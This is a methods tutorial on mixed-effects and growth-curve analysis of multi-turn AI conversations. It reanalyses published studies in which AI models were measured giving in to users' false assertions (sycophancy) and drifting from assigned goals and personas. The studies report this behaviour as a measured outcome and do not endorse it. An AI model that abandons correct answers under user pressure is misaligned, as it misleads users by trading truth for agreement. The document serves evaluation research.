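In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler give different advice for ecological data with few groups. They suggest starting with random intercepts when the data-generating process is unclear, testing for random slopes by simulation, and switching to fixed effects only if the fit is singular. A fixed-effects model estimates each group's level and slope freely. Switching to one would change the question for conversations, because the average of 40 fixed slopes has a standard error of 0.0074 that applies only to those 40 conversations.

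### Yes/no and ordered labels

Many judges only record whether a reply is sycophantic. A logistic mixed model uses the same level and slope for each conversation, but to predict the log-odds of the behaviour. Odds are the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence:

$$\log\frac{P(y_{ct}=1)}{P(y_{ct}=0)}=(\alpha+u_c)+(\beta+v_c)\,d_t$$

A logistic mixed model for yes/no scores has no separate residual variance, because the probability of a yes already determines how much the score varies. To compute an intraclass correlation, analysts assume a continuous tendency behind each label, with a residual variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29.

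In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to sycophancy in five AI models that reason about images. A user asserted a wrong answer to a question that the AI model had answered correctly without pressure. The user did this in one of five styles, such as a flat statement or a claim of authority, either with the question or in a follow-up. Each question has its own random intercept because it appeared under all five styles. For sycophancy in the AI model's reasoning, the intercept variance was 2.745, which gives an intraclass correlation of 2.745 / (2.745 + 3.29), or 45%. A question one standard deviation above average has about 5.2 times an average question's odds of a sycophantic response.

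Odds ratios from a mixed model compare responses to the same question, and they are larger than those computed from overall rates. Islam and colleagues estimate that the odds of sycophancy in the final answer to a single prompt are 6.5 times as high with a claim of authority as with an expression of conviction. The average rates over the five models are 45.1% and 24.0%, which gives an odds ratio of 2.6. Averaging over different questions explains much of this kind of gap. If one question goes from 2% to 12% and another from 50% to 87%, the odds rise 6.5-fold for each, but the average rate goes from 26% to 49%, an odds ratio of 2.8. A slope in log-odds from a mixed model therefore isn't comparable with one from a pooled logistic regression, even when both are correct.

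Islam and colleagues did not include random slopes, although style and timing both vary within each question. The effect of a follow-up challenge could easily differ between questions, so the published p-values are probably too small. Adding random slopes is unlikely to overturn the largest effects. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 76% (95% interval 72–81%) with a single prompt to 96% (93–98%) with a follow-up. These intervals come from a bootstrap by question, which allows questions to respond differently. Smaller differences are less certain, such as the one between claims of authority and appeals to social consensus in a single prompt (odds ratio 1.47, p = 0.0035).

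A cumulative logit model is the standard choice for ordered labels, such as the five levels of agreement in Ko and Geiping's debates. It assumes a continuous tendency behind the labels and estimates the cut points between them, so the team doesn't have to assume that the step from rejection to neutrality is as large as the step from mild to explicit agreement. A linear model is usually adequate for a score from 0 to 10 that rarely reaches either end. It is less suitable when most labels are at the top of the scale, because a conversation that starts there can't score any higher and its slope will look flat.

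Binary and ordinal models also need more conversations, because a conversation in which every reply gets the same label contains little information about its slope. The usual software approximates the likelihood, and the approximation can be poor when conversations are short and differ a lot from one another.

### Users, scenarios and models

A mixed-effects model can include several groupings at once. In the earlier example of ten simulated users with four conversations each, the team would add a random intercept and slope for each user to those for each conversation. The model can also include crossed groupings, such as users and topics. The team has to decide whether each grouping needs a random slope. If scores change over turns differently for different users, a random intercept for users isn't enough for reliable inference about the overall trend.

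*Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) refines the maximal rule for tests of interactions, such as a difference in trend between two models. If each conversation involves only one of the models, the analysis should include a random slope for turn number for each conversation, but it can't include one for the difference between models. If the team runs every scenario with both models, the difference between the two trends can vary from scenario to scenario, and the analysis should allow for that too.

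Prompt wording can also be a grouping factor. Islam and colleagues found that all five styles of pressure differed clearly from their neighbours in the ranking for single prompts. They then wrote three more wordings of each style and let the effect vary by wording. Statement and authority remained distinct, but conviction could no longer be distinguished from belief or social consensus. They ran this check on a subset of the data, so the smaller sample may explain part of the lost precision.

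Researchers have to decide whether to treat the language models as random or fixed. Islam and colleagues treat their five as fixed, so their results concern those five. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) treat theirs as random. They ran 1.2 million trials with 500 medical questions and five open-weight language models, and fitted logistic regressions with random intercepts for questions and language models. When a user challenged a correct answer, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times as high for a question prone to it as for an average question, and 5.6 times as high for a language model prone to it as for an average one. The second figure is rough because it comes from only five models.

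One of their main findings is that fabricated evidence makes a follow-up challenge less effective. Compared with no source, the odds of sycophancy were 0.63 times as high with one fabricated source and 0.49 times as high with several. But the models responded very differently:

| Sycophancy after a follow-up challenge | No source | One fabricated source | Several fabricated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
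| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 4.54% | 1.57% | 1.96% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14.76% | 4.56% | 6.60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.91% | 12.55% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 16.05% | 14.29% | 12.02% |

With one source, the rate for Qwen2.5 rose by more than half. Random intercepts can't represent this, since they shift a model's rate by the same amount in every condition. A simple check is to compute the log odds ratio for each model and run a t test on the five values. The average odds ratios are 0.62 for one source and 0.48 for several, almost the same as in the published analysis. But the p-values are 0.22 and about 0.05, and the 95% interval for one source runs from 0.25 to 1.5. The finding may hold well for the average of these five models, but as a claim about language models in general it has only five observations behind it, however many trials each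 model gets.

### PRISM-X and the effect of previous scores

*PRISM-X* seems to suggest that random intercepts for conversations are unnecessary. Kirk and colleagues analysed how sycophancy passes between users and models from turn to turn. They tried an intercept for each conversation, found that it explained less than 1% of the variance, and kept intercepts only for participants. (The main text still describes intercepts for both.)

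However, their regressions predict the model's sycophancy from its own score one turn earlier as well as from the user's sycophancy, and they predict the user's sycophancy in a similar way. If a conversation has a high level throughout, the previous score is already high and accounts for much of the difference from other conversations, so the intercept accounts only for what remains.

In short conversations, the previous score can absorb all the differences in level. Suppose conversations differ only in level, with 41% of the variance between them as in the running example, and no reply influences the next. Each conversation has four scored turns, so three rows have a previous score. Given many such conversations, maximum likelihood would estimate a carry-over of 0.41 from each turn to the next and a variance of zero for the conversation intercepts. Both estimates are wrong because the standard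 model treats a conversation's first score as unrelated to its intercept. With 20 turns, the first score matters much less, and both estimates are about right.

The conversations in this part of *PRISM-X* were short, and the published counts imply an average of fewer than three usable rows per conversation. So the figure of less than 1% doesn't show that conversations have nearly the same level of sycophancy, and the estimated carry-over of 0.39 in the models' sycophancy may partly reflect stable differences between conversations. The participants' share of the variance also looks smaller in these regressions, at 7–8% in the human turn-by-turn data compared with 27% for sycophancy scores of whole conversations. Some of that drop is due to noise in single-turn scores.

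Keeping participants as a grouping was sensible, but most of the study's linear models give participants only random intercepts. Participants rated a model fine-tuned on their own earlier preferences 1.46 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than one fine-tuned on everyone's preferences (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests). The case for personalization depends on people wanting different things, so this difference presumably varies from person to person. If its standard deviation across people were 10 points, the standard error would rise from about 0.67 to 0.77, and the uncorrected p-value from about 0.03 to 0.06. The personalized model's 5.78-point advantage over the model without this fine-tuning is too large for such an adjustment to matter.

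### Mixed-effects or cluster-robust standard errors

For a linear trend in conversations of equal length, a mixed-effects model with random slopes and a cluster-robust standard error with the usual correction give essentially the same answer. This holds even when neighbouring turns are correlated, although the mixed-effects model assumes independent residuals:

| Dependence in the 40 conversations | Correct standard error | Random intercepts only | Random slopes, or cluster-robust |
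|---|---|---|---|
| Levels differ | 0.0074 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Levels and slopes differ | 0.0146 | 0.0079 | 0.0146 |
| Levels differ, lag-1 correlation 0.5 | 0.0114 | 0.0070 | 0.0114 |
| Levels and slopes differ, lag-1 correlation 0.5 | 0.0170 | 0.0076 | 0.0170 |

Serial correlation makes the fitted slopes vary more, and the random slopes absorb this extra variation, so the estimated slope variance is too large. In the third row, every conversation has the same true trend, yet the estimated slope standard deviation would be about 0.06. A team that wants to know how much the true trends differ, or what share of conversations decline, has to model the serial correlation too.

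A cluster-robust standard error needs only independent clusters and enough of them. A mixed-effects model also needs a roughly correct description of the dependence within clusters, but it can estimate how much conversations differ, handle crossed groupings in one analysis, and pull noisy estimates for single conversations towards the average.

If the mixed-effects model gives a much smaller standard error than the cluster-robust formula, such as 0.0079 compared with 0.0146, the model is most likely missing a random slope. With yes/no labels, the coefficients are less directly comparable, because a logistic mixed model describes change within a conversation and a pooled logistic regression describes change in the overall rate. In that case, it is better to compare the predicted rates at turn 1 and turn 20, averaged over conversations.

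## Growth curves and the shape of change over a conversation

A slope gives the average change per turn but doesn't show when the change happens. A score that falls a little at every turn can have the same slope as one that drops during the first few replies and then stays level. A growth curve is a mixed-effects model that specifies the shape of the population's average change and lets each conversation deviate from it at random. A model with a random level and slope for each conversation is a straight-line growth curve.

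### The common shapes

In this table, $t$ is the turn number and $d_t$ is the turn number minus its average, as before.

| Shape | Average score at turn $t$ | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Line | $\alpha+\beta d_t$ | The same change at every turn |
| Quadratic | $\alpha+\beta d_t+\gamma d_t^2$ | Change that speeds up or slows down steadily and eventually reverses |
| Logarithmic | $\alpha+\beta\log t$ | The same change for each doubling, so as much from turn 1 to 2 as from turn 10 to 20 |
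| Piecewise | $\alpha+\beta_1\min(t,k)+\beta_2\max(t-k,0)$ | One slope up to turn $k$ and another after it |
| Levelling off | $A+(B-A)\lambda^{t-1}$ | A start at $B$, then a gap to the plateau $A$ that shrinks by the same factor at every turn |
| Separate averages | $\mu_t$ | Nothing about the shape |

All of these except the levelling-off curve are ordinary regressions with extra predictors. The levelling-off curve needs software that fits nonlinear models, so analysts often approximate it with one of the others.

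The average curve may not look like any single conversation. In the two-state chain from the section on serial correlation, the probability of staying in the sycophantic state is 0.8, and the probability of staying in the non-sycophantic state is 0.9. If every conversation starts without sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies rises to 10% at turn 2, 17% at turn 3 and 22% at turn 4, and levels off at 33%. This average curve is smooth, with $\lambda=0.7$, although each conversation switches abruptly between the two states.

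### Fitting a line to a score that settles

Suppose the team's average sycophancy score starts at 6 and settles at 4, and the gap shrinks by 40% per turn. The score is 5.2 at turn 2, 4.3 at turn 5 and practically 4 from turn 10 onwards. A straight line fitted to this curve has a different slope for each length of conversation:

| Turns per conversation | Fitted slope per turn | Change from first to last turn, according to the line | Change from turn 1 to turn 100, according to the line |
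|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.184 | −1.7 | −18.3 |
| 20 | −0.060 | −1.1 | −6.0 |
| 40 | −0.017 | −0.7 | −1.7 |

The true change is −2.0 in every case. Three teams could study the same behaviour, compute their standard errors correctly, and still report slopes that differ by a factor of 11. Extrapolating is especially risky. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* multiplies its slopes by 99, which is safe only if the change is steady. Multiplying the slope from the 10-turn conversations here by 99 would predict a fall of 18 points on a 10-point scale.

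Adding a quadratic term helps, but a parabola can't stay flat after it falls. In the 20-turn conversations, the best-fitting quadratic falls until about turn 14 and then climbs by 0.4 points before turn 20. This climb comes only from the shape of the parabola, though readers could mistake it for a recovery.

The linear coefficient in a quadratic model is the slope at the point where the turn number is zero, so its meaning also depends on where zero is set. For this curve it is −0.06 with zero at the middle of the conversation, −0.25 with zero at turn 1, and +0.13 with zero at turn 20, although the fitted curve is the same in all three cases. A paper that reports "the linear effect of turn" from such a model therefore has to state how it centred the turn number. Many psychologists use orthogonal polynomials, which rescale the terms so that adding a quadratic leaves the linear coefficient unchanged.

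### Comparing shapes

Analysts compare shapes by their log-likelihood. If one shape is a special case of another, they can use a likelihood-ratio test. For example, a line is a piecewise curve whose two slopes are equal. If the simpler shape is correct, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. The test requires fitting both models by ordinary rather than restricted maximum likelihood, because restricted likelihoods are not comparable between models with different average curves.

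A logarithmic curve is not a special case of a piecewise one, so comparing those two requires an information criterion. The two usual ones are

$$\mathrm{AIC}=-2\log L+2p,\qquad \mathrm{BIC}=-2\log L+p\log n$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the sample size. Lower values are better. With dependent scores it isn't obvious whether $n$ should be the number of scores or of conversations, and software usually counts scores.

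Both methods rely on the model correctly describing how turns depend on each other. If it doesn't, noise that persists over several turns can look like a bend in the average curve.

### The equilibrium model of drift

A levelling-off curve follows naturally from a process in which each score depends on the last. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose such a process for the drift of a model away from its original goal. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Here it compares the test model's probabilities for the next piece of text with those of GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference. With $D_t$ for the divergence at turn $t$, their recursion is

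$$D_{t+1}=D_t+g(D_t)+\eta_t-\delta_t$$

where $g$ is the systematic change at a given level of divergence, $\eta_t$ is noise, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a corrective prompt, such as a reminder of the goal. The equilibrium $D^*$ is the level at which the expected change is zero.

To estimate it, they regress the change from one turn to the next on the current level, $D_{t+1}-D_t=a+bD_t$, which gives $D^*=-a/b$. Apart from noise, this means

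$$D_{t+1}-D^*=(1+b)(D_t-D^*)$$

so the gap to the equilibrium is multiplied by $1+b$ at every turn. If $b$ is between −1 and 0, the result is the levelling-off curve with $\lambda=1+b$. If $b$ is −1, the process has no memory at all. Below −1 it overshoots, and below −2 the overshoots grow without limit.

In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user's instructions increasingly conflicted with those rules. The conversations had eight turns, and one condition included reminders at turns 3 and 6.

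| Test model | $b$ without reminders | Equilibrium without reminders | $b$ with reminders | Equilibrium with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues take the negative values of $b$ as evidence of a restoring force that pulls the model back towards equilibrium. But independent noise around a constant level also gives a $b$ of −1, since an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. Such noise would give an R-squared of 0.5. The published R-squared is 0.494 for both GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders, so the "equilibrium" for these two is probably just the average.

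A negative $b$ doesn't rule out unlimited drift either. Eight turns give only seven changes, and in a series that short even a random walk would usually produce a negative estimate. The value of −2.44 for Llama 8B is outside the stable range, so taken literally it describes a process that never settles.

The other experiment gives stronger evidence that reminders help, and that evidence doesn't depend on the recursion. In simulated customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6–12% in three models and raised a judge's alignment scores by 16–27%. Divergence also stayed within a narrow band from early to late turns. This is good evidence against rapid, runaway drift in conversations of this length, but a flat line describes the pattern as well as a model with an equilibrium does.

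### The persona-drift experiment

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger decline, with a clear bend. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek also played the friend. Each combination of model, symptom level and experimental condition (of which there were six) had 25 conversations of 28 turns, for a total of 1,200 conversations.

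After every four turns, all four models rated the student's behaviour in the latest segment on 18 items from a clinical questionnaire. Their average ratings add up to a score from 0 to 54, and a decline in that score indicates drift. The models' input included neither the persona's description nor the earlier segments, so an impression from early turns could not affect later scores.

In the control condition, the student model received no further instructions. Four conditions repeated either the full persona description or a two-sentence reminder. They did this either on a fixed schedule (after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6) or whenever the score had moved far enough from that conversation's first score (at least 4.3 or 4.4 points, depending on symptom level). In the last condition, a monitoring model compared current and initial ratings item by item and wrote an instruction about the behaviours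 that had changed. Each intervention applied only to the student's next reply.

Leins and colleagues chose the shape from the 200 control conversations:

| Shape | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 6 | 8,893.0 | 8,924.4 |
| Quadratic | 7 | 8,773.4 | 8,810.1 |
| Logarithmic | 6 | 8,723.9 | 8,755.3 |
| Separate average for each checkpoint | 11 | 8,711.2 | 8,768.8 |
| Piecewise, with the bend at checkpoint 2 | 7 | 8,705.8 | 8,742.5 |

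The piecewise curve fits far better than the line, with a chi-squared of 189.19 on one degree of freedom. The bend was set at checkpoint 2, without a search for the best location, because interventions could first affect checkpoint 3. The published BIC values use all 1,400 scores as the sample size, but using the 200 conversations instead doesn't change the ranking.

The table also allows a test that the paper doesn't report. The piecewise curve is a special case of the model with separate averages, so the two can be compared using their AIC values, which imply a chi-squared of 2.6 on four degrees of freedom (p = 0.62). The test therefore gives no evidence that the decline after checkpoint 2 departs from a straight line.

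The average control score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The slope after the bend was about −2.39 points per checkpoint, which implies that roughly 8 points of the drop came in the first interval. A single line would have a slope of about −3.0, which would underestimate the initial drop and overestimate the decline afterward. The piecewise curve can't be extended far, because it would reach zero, the bottom of the scale, at around turn 41.

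The main analysis gives each condition its own slope before and after the bend, and each conversation a random intercept and a random slope. All five interventions slowed the later decline (p < 0.001 for each after correction for five tests):

| Condition | Slope after the bend | Reduction in that slope | Average change from first to last checkpoint | Reduction in that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
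| Control | −2.39 | | −19.9 | |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | −1.56 | 35% | −13.1 | 34% |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | −1.86 | 22% | −16.0 | 20% |
| Full persona, triggered by drift | −1.47 | 38% | −13.3 | 33% |
| Reminder, triggered by drift | −1.74 | 27% | −16.0 | 20% |
| Behaviour-specific instruction | −0.32 | 87% | −7.7 | 61% |

The 87% figure is accurate for the slope after the bend, but it leaves out the early drop, which happened before any intervention. Over the whole conversation, behaviour-specific instruction prevented about 61% of the average decline.

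A straight line after the bend also misses a zigzag in the two fixed-schedule conditions. With full reinjection, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a prompt and fell by an average of 5.2 across intervals without one, though the second average includes the early drop. Because the last checkpoint comes just after a prompt and checkpoint 2 does not, the fitted slope is flatter. If each prompt raises only the next score, and always by the same amount, the published numbers imply a lift of 2.6 points and an underlying slope of −1.8 instead of −1.56. The reduction would then be 25% instead of 35%.

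Some of the fits were singular or gave convergence warnings. Leins and colleagues removed the correlation between random intercepts and slopes for the singular fits, and tried other optimizers for several of the models. The estimated slopes hardly changed, but this is limited reassurance, because when every conversation has the same seven checkpoints and the conditions are balanced, the estimated slopes are the same whatever values the random-effect variances take. A poor random-effects structure would affect the standard errors instead. Leins and colleagues claim only that the estimates are numerically stable.

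Those standard errors are worth checking because the average curve bends, but the random slope is a single line across all seven checkpoints, so conversations can't differ separately in their early drop and later decline. Fitting a line to checkpoints 2–7 of each conversation and comparing the slopes with a t test would avoid this problem. The effect of behaviour-specific instruction is 15.6 standard errors from zero and would remain significant after any plausible correction. The advantage of full reinjection over reminders (0.28 points per checkpoint, corrected p = 0.008) would lose significance if its standard error were about 25% too small. Timing made no significant difference (p = 0.77 after correction).

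More fundamentally, it is unclear what the judges measured. The four models agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.97 for their average), but they also played the students, and no human rated the conversations. The monitor that wrote the behaviour-specific instructions used the same 18 items that determined the outcome, so its advantage may partly come from prompting the student to mention those items.

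The early drop may reflect which turns the judge sees rather than drift. A student who described losing homework in the first four turns has little reason to mention it again, so a judge who sees only turns 5–8 would give a lower rating.

Leins and colleagues' scores kept falling, whereas Dongre and colleagues found equilibria. To explain the difference, Leins and colleagues note that the two studies measure different things and that, in task-oriented conversations, the other party's requests may keep reinforcing the model's goal.

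### False positives in eye-tracking research

Psycholinguists have used growth curves for years to analyse eye movements. In a typical experiment, people hear a sentence while looking at several pictures, and a camera records what they look at every few milliseconds. The analyst averages the trials into a curve showing how often people look at the target picture over time, fits a polynomial to it, and tests whether the polynomial's terms differ between two kinds of sentence.

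Huang and Snedeker (2020), in *Evidence from the visual world paradigm raises questions about unaccusativity*, ran three such experiments to replicate an earlier finding about two classes of verbs. Growth curves gave highly significant differences every time, but on different terms in each experiment. Huang and Snedeker then shuffled the data so that no true difference could remain. They swapped the labels of the two verb classes with 50% probability for each of the 40 items, refitted the growth curves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

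A valid test would have been significant in about 5% of the shuffles. The actual rates were 64–69% for the linear term, 50–59% for the quadratic, 38–44% for the cubic and 18–38% for the quartic. For most terms, a p-value would have needed to be below 0.0001 to be significant at a true 5% level. Logistic regressions on long time windows did much better, with rates of 3–5% for the main effect of verb class and 6–16% for its interaction with the picture shown.

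Huang and Snedeker list several possible causes, including serial correlation, using a linear model for a yes/no outcome, and averaging over items. They don't say which matters most. Serial correlation was strong. It remained significant for up to 1,260 milliseconds, or 63 samples, and was still present after they grouped the data into 200-millisecond bins.

In the online follow-up *Are growth curve analyses very anti-conservative?*, Rabgaliati reanalysed a dataset from Huang and described the false-positive rate as about 50%. The original model let each of 60 participants have their own average curve but assumed that the difference between the two verb classes followed the same curve for everyone. Under that model, the quadratic difference was 4.4 standard errors from zero. When Rabgaliati let this difference vary between participants too, the estimate barely changed, but its standard error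 rose from 0.036 to 0.115, leaving it 1.4 standard errors from zero (t = −1.42).

If the true standard error is 0.115 and the test uses 0.036, it will find a significant quadratic difference about 54% of the time when there is none. The same calculation gives 61% for the linear term. Both predicted false-positive rates are close to what Huang and Snedeker found by shuffling, so the missing random effects seem to account for most of the problem. Random effects need not reflect lasting differences between people. They also absorb the distinctive curve produced when someone happens to keep looking at one picture for a second.

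Baayen, van Rij and colleagues (2016), in *Autocorrelated errors in experimental data in the language sciences*, describe a similar case with pitch. The data are 480 recordings of compound nouns, each measured at 100 points in time. Pitch contours differed significantly between types of compound when each compound had its own random line, but the difference disappeared when each had its own random curve. So a random slope is not enough if the effect under test is a curve.

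### Whether conversations have the same problem

The eye-tracking curves in Rabgaliati's dataset have about 80 time points each, many more than most conversations have turns. With the same variances but only seven independent, widely spaced scores per curve, the false-positive rate would fall from 54% to about 8% for the quadratic term and from 61% to about 13% for the linear term. The model would still omit the random effects, but with fewer scores, the noise in fitting each curve would make up much more of the true uncertainty, and the model already accounts for that noise.

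As with Barr's rule for interactions, the problem arises only when the same unit appears in both conditions, such as a scenario that the team runs with two models. It can't occur in the persona-drift experiment, because each conversation belongs to only one condition and has its own random slope. The remaining risk there is that the random slopes are straight while the average curve bends.

Suppose the 40 conversations in the running example also differ in curvature, by enough to move the ends of a typical conversation 0.9 points relative to its middle. A quadratic model with random intercepts and slopes but no random curvature would then produce a false quadratic trend about 17% of the time with 20 scored turns, and 10% of the time with seven. Testing several terms further raises the chance of a false positive. Even with perfect standard errors, testing four independent polynomial terms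 gives at least one false positive 19% of the time.

Shuffling works for conversations too. If the team has 20 conversations with each of two models, it can randomly reassign the model labels to whole conversations and refit the growth curve, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often the difference in trend is significant at the 5% level. If that happens in much more than 5% of the shuffles, the growth curve's p-values are too small, whatever the cause. If both models were run on the same scenarios, the team should instead randomly swap the two labels within each scenario.

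### Serial correlation inside the model

A growth curve can include serial correlation directly. Instead of independent residuals, the analyst assumes

$$r_{ct}=\rho\,r_{c,t-1}+\varepsilon_{ct}$$

which is the first-order dependence from the section on serial correlation, with $\rho$ as the lag-1 correlation of the residuals and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ as new noise. The R package nlme estimates $\rho$ together with the other parameters, while lme4 has no simple option for it. In the software that Baayen and colleagues use, the analyst marks where each series begins and sets $\rho$ by hand, with the lag-1 correlation of the residuals as a first guess.

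Their examples needed very different values of $\rho$. In an experiment where people read out verbs, random slopes removed the long-lasting correlation in some participants' response times, and a $\rho$ of 0.3 removed most of what was left in the others. The pitch recordings needed 0.98. The same $\rho$ applies to every series, so a high value creates artificial negative correlation in series that had little correlation to begin with. Correcting for correlation doesn't always weaken effects. In the verb experiment, one predictor's t value went from −1.87 with random lines to −2.16 with random curves and a $\rho$ of 0.3.

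In short conversations, $\rho$ and the random slopes can both explain the same data. A run of high scores late in a conversation could be a real upward trend or a chance deviation that took several turns to fade. In the earlier example, where all conversations share one trend and the lag-1 correlation is 0.5, a model with random slopes but no $\rho$ gave a false slope standard deviation of about 0.06 points per turn with 20 turns per conversation. With five turns per conversation, it would be 0.31.

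Comparing the covariances of pairs of turns near the middle of a conversation can help distinguish slope differences from serial correlation. With the running example's random slopes and independent residuals, the covariance is almost the same for turns 10 and 11 (1.00) as for turns 8 and 13 (0.96). With serial correlation of 0.5 and no slope differences, the covariances are 1.72 and 1.05. There are many such pairs in twenty turns but very few in five.

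Adding serial correlation to a model can change the estimated variances of other random effects too. *Alternative covariance structures in mixed-effects models* fits a levelling-off curve to performance over repeated trials. Adding serial correlation raised the estimated variance of people's starting levels from 91.7 to 137 and lowered that of their plateaus from 68.0 to 61.5.

The effect of leaving out $\rho$ depends on whether the model has random slopes. In simulations, Kwok, West and Green (2007), in *The impact of misspecifying the within-subject covariance structure*, found that too simple a residual structure usually inflated the variances of the random effects and the standard errors of the average growth parameters, so tests lost power. In the running example, with differing levels and a lag-1 correlation of 0.5, the loss would be tiny, since the correct model would reduce the standard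 error of the slope only from 0.0114 to 0.0111. *The performance of multilevel growth curve models* (2009) likewise reports mostly accurate tests of the average curve when the model left out serial correlation. However, estimates of the random effects were often poor even when the model was correct, and fit criteria were especially unreliable for small samples with short series.

With random intercepts alone, the standard error is too small, as in the earlier comparison. Adding $\rho$ fixes this only if the correlation fades as the model assumes. In simulations for *Statistical analysis of longitudinal data on tumour growth in mice experiments*, a first-order model worked acceptably when the true correlations were close to that pattern, but its false-positive rate rose as the correlations differed more from it. Differences in trend between conversations don't fade, so adding $\rho$ can't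 replace random slopes.

For a claim about the average trend, $\rho$ is therefore optional once the model has random slopes. A claim about how much conversations differ requires both $\rho$ and random slopes, and conversations long enough to distinguish their effects. Using a very flexible residual structure to avoid the choice is risky. When Kwok and colleagues let every variance and covariance between time points take its own value in a mixed model, the standard errors of the growth parameters were generally too small.

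## Conversations of unequal length

The 40 conversations in the running example all have 20 turns, which is easy to arrange with simulated users, but real users stop whenever they like. In a collection of real chats, every conversation has a first turn but only some have a fifteenth, so the early and late averages come from different sets of conversations. If long conversations score differently from short ones from the start, this creates a composition effect, in which the average score changes with turn number even when the scores within each conversation stay the same.

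### A trend that no conversation shows

Suppose the team collects 80 real conversations. Sixty have five turns and score 3 for sycophancy at every turn. The other 20 have 20 turns and score 5 at every turn, perhaps because users who like flattery invite more of it and stay longer. The average score is 3.5 at each of the first five turns. From turn 6 onwards it is 5, because only the long conversations are left.

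A pooled regression on these 700 rows gives

$$\hat b=\frac{\sum_i d_i\,(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i d_i^2}=\frac{2{,}571}{23{,}543}\approx 0.109$$

where $y_i$ is a score and $d_i$ is its turn number minus the average. That is a rise of about 2.1 points from turn 1 to turn 20, although all 80 conversations have a slope of exactly zero.

Clustering doesn't help, because the pooled slope doesn't measure change within a conversation. The conversation bootstrap gives a standard error of about 0.009 and a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.13. With 8,000 conversations in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.107–0.111. The bootstrap estimates how much the pooled slope would vary with other conversations from the same population, where its true value is 0.109.

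The problem is easy to see in a plot that also shows how many conversations contribute to each turn. Here the count falls from 80 to 20 exactly where the average jumps. The team can also redraw the curve using only conversations that reached turn 20, which gives a flat line at 5.

### Within- and between-conversation slopes

The within-conversation slope describes how a score changes as a conversation goes on, while the between-conversation slope describes how the average scores of conversations differ with their average turn number. The two slopes can have opposite signs. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, give an example from American politics, where richer states tend to elect Democrats but richer voters within a state tend to support Republicans.

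A conversation's average turn number is just its length in another form: $\bar t_c=(m_c+1)/2$ for a conversation of $m_c$ turns. It is 3 for the short conversations and 10.5 for the long ones, so the between-conversation slope is 2 points divided by 7.5, or 0.267. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat b_{\text{pooled}}=(1-\lambda)\,\hat b_{\text{within}}+\lambda\,\hat b_{\text{between}}$$

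Here $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in turn number that lies between conversations. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.41, and $0.41\times 0.267$ gives the 0.109. When all conversations have the same length, $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled slope equals the within-conversation slope.

There are several ways to separate the two slopes. The team can give each conversation its own intercept, as a fixed quantity rather than a random one. Or it can centre the turn number within each conversation and include the conversation's average as a second predictor:

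$$y_{ct}=\beta_0+\beta_W\,(t-\bar t_c)+\beta_B\,\bar t_c+u_c+r_ct$$

The coefficient $\beta_W$ is the within-conversation slope and $\beta_B$ the between-conversation slope. An equivalent version, which Yair Mundlak proposed in 1978, keeps the raw turn number and adds $\bar t_c$. The coefficient of turn number is still $\beta_W$, but the coefficient of $\bar t_c$ is the difference $\beta_B-\beta_W$. Testing whether this difference is zero shows whether length matters. Bell and colleagues point out that the Hausman test tests the same difference, although analysts often treat it as a test of whether to use fixed or random effects.

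Since $\bar t_c$ depends only on length, the team can add the number of turns as a predictor. This works even if the relation between length and level isn't a straight line, because with fixed slopes the centred turn number is uncorrelated with anything that stays constant within a conversation.

Centring corrects the slope but not its standard error, so the team still needs random slopes or clustering by conversation.

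### What random intercepts leave behind

A model with random intercepts but no term for length removes only part of the bias. The model treats a conversation's level as unrelated to its turn numbers, which is false when long conversations score higher. Bell and Jones (2014), in *Explaining Fixed Effects*, describe this as omitted-variable bias and recommend Mundlak's formulation to correct it.

According to Bell and colleagues, such a model averages the two slopes in proportion to their precision:

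$$\hat b=\frac{w_W\,\hat b_{\text{within}}+w_B\,\hat b_{\text{between}}}{w_W+w_B},\qquad w=\frac{1}{\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

Suppose the scores in the 80 conversations vary around 3 and 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the running example. The standard error is then about 0.010 for the within-conversation slope and about 0.032 for the between-conversation slope. The between-conversation slope gets 9% of the weight, so the model's estimated slope would be about 0.024, which is 2.5 standard errors from zero. This is much better than 0.109, but it is still statistically significant even though there is no trend.

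Longer conversations reduce the bias because they determine the within-conversation slope more precisely. With lengths of 20 and 80 turns instead of five and 20, the false rise from first to last turn would be 0.14 points instead of 0.46. Random slopes increase the bias because they make the within-conversation slope less precise. If true slopes varied with a standard deviation of 0.08, the estimated slope for lengths of five and 20 turns would rise from 0.024 to about 0.06. So a random-slope model, which gives the right standard error when lengths are equal, can give a worse estimate when they are unequal unless it includes conversation length.

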